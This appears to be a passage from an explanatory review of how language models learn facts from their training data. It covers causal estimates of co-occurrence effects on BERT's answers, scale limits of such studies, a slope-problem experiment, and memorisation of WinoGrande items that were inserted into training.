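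*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter model after pretraining. Training eight times longer on the same statement of a fact did not improve answers to questions that required applying the fact, combining it with others or reasoning from an altered version of it. Testing only whether the model can complete the original sentence would not reveal this.

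### Estimating a causal effect without retraining

Because training a large model several times is expensive, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects from existing models and their training data. They had 32 models, including two versions of BERT, fill in the blank in sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". In their example, Chicago appears with Obama more often than any other place does, so a model that follows this count and ignores the word "born" will wrongly answer "Chicago".

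The estimate starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In this graph, facts about the world affect how often a subject and an object appear together. The facts, these co-occurrence counts and the ways of phrasing a relation produce the sentences in the corpus. The corpus determines the trained model, and the model and the test sentence determine the answer. The graph is an assumption that the researchers reached by discussion.

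To estimate the effect of one variable *X* on an outcome *Y*, they had to adjust for variables *Z* that could influence both:

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*)

The term do(*X*) means setting *X* by intervention instead of observing it. The formula compares cases with the same value of *Z* and then averages over all values of *Z*. For co-occurrence, *X* was whether an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject, and *Z* was the co-occurrence count, divided into five ranges. The researchers also paired each top object with the next most frequent one for the same subject and sentence. For example, the browser Safari appeared with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256.

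In ordinary sentences, the word that appears most frequently with the subject is often also the right answer. Elazar and colleagues therefore added sentences that kept the type of answer but changed the relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". If BERT still predicts "Apple", the prediction probably depends on the association between "Safari" and "Apple" and not on the verb.

The estimated effects, in percentage points, were:

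| Proposed influence on the answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence appeared in training | 2.95 | 4.14 |
| The object appeared most often with this wording | 12.42 | 9.27 |
| The object appeared most often with this subject | 18.54 | 19.81 |

Co-occurrence with the subject had the largest effect. This helps explain why pair counts predict trivia accuracy and why frequent pairs can lead to confident errors. The small effect of exact sentences suggests that BERT rarely depended on memorising a particular wording, although the test didn't match sentences that differed only in punctuation.

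These estimates are weaker evidence than an experiment because they depend on the graph being correct. The formula for co-occurrence with the subject doesn't adjust for how common the object is overall, or for whether it is the correct answer. The ordinary sentences remained in the analysis, so some of the effect could be correct recall. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured variable could bias their results, but they did not test how strong it would have to be to change them.

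### From invented facts to real facts and reasoning

Invented biographies leave out much of what helps or hinders a model with real facts. Their details are independent, so a model can't use a person's name or any other detail to predict the rest. The people are also all new to the model. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that models briefly learned updates about entities that were common in pretraining and learned almost nothing about rare ones. That comparison used observed frequencies, so it has the usual confounders, but it suggests that a model may learn more from an extra exposure when it already knows something about the subject.

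The models are also small. Allen-Zhu and Li's main results come from models with at most 500 million parameters, and the largest model in the Hubble experiment has 8 billion and was trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues looked for their power law in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families by finding how popular a PopQA subject had to be for accuracy to reach 60%. The required popularity generally fell as models grew, but at different rates in each family. This test measured popularity by page views and didn't control exposures, so it doesn't confirm the threshold in larger models.

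Very few experiments of this kind test reasoning. In one, Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Each coordinate was a random whole number from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million problems. They varied the corpus's share of the training mixture and tested the models on 1,000 random problems. Accuracy again rose suddenly once the share or the model was large enough. With so many possible problems, the models probably learned at least part of a procedure, so a frequency threshold alone can't show that a skill consists of memorised answers.

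Exposure to individual problems can have a much narrower effect. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun a sentence refers to, into the training data. Accuracy fell on questions they had not inserted, and when the test used a different format, accuracy was lower on the inserted questions than on unseen ones. The models had apparently memorised the questions in one form without getting better at the task.

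The slope experiment varied how often a whole task appeared in training, and the earlier BERT experiment, which tested grammar, varied how often individual verbs appeared. Neither tested the finding about GPT-J and multiplication. Testing it would require training models on corpora that differ in how often 23 appears but contain the same number of multiplication examples, then comparing the models' accuracy on the same products.
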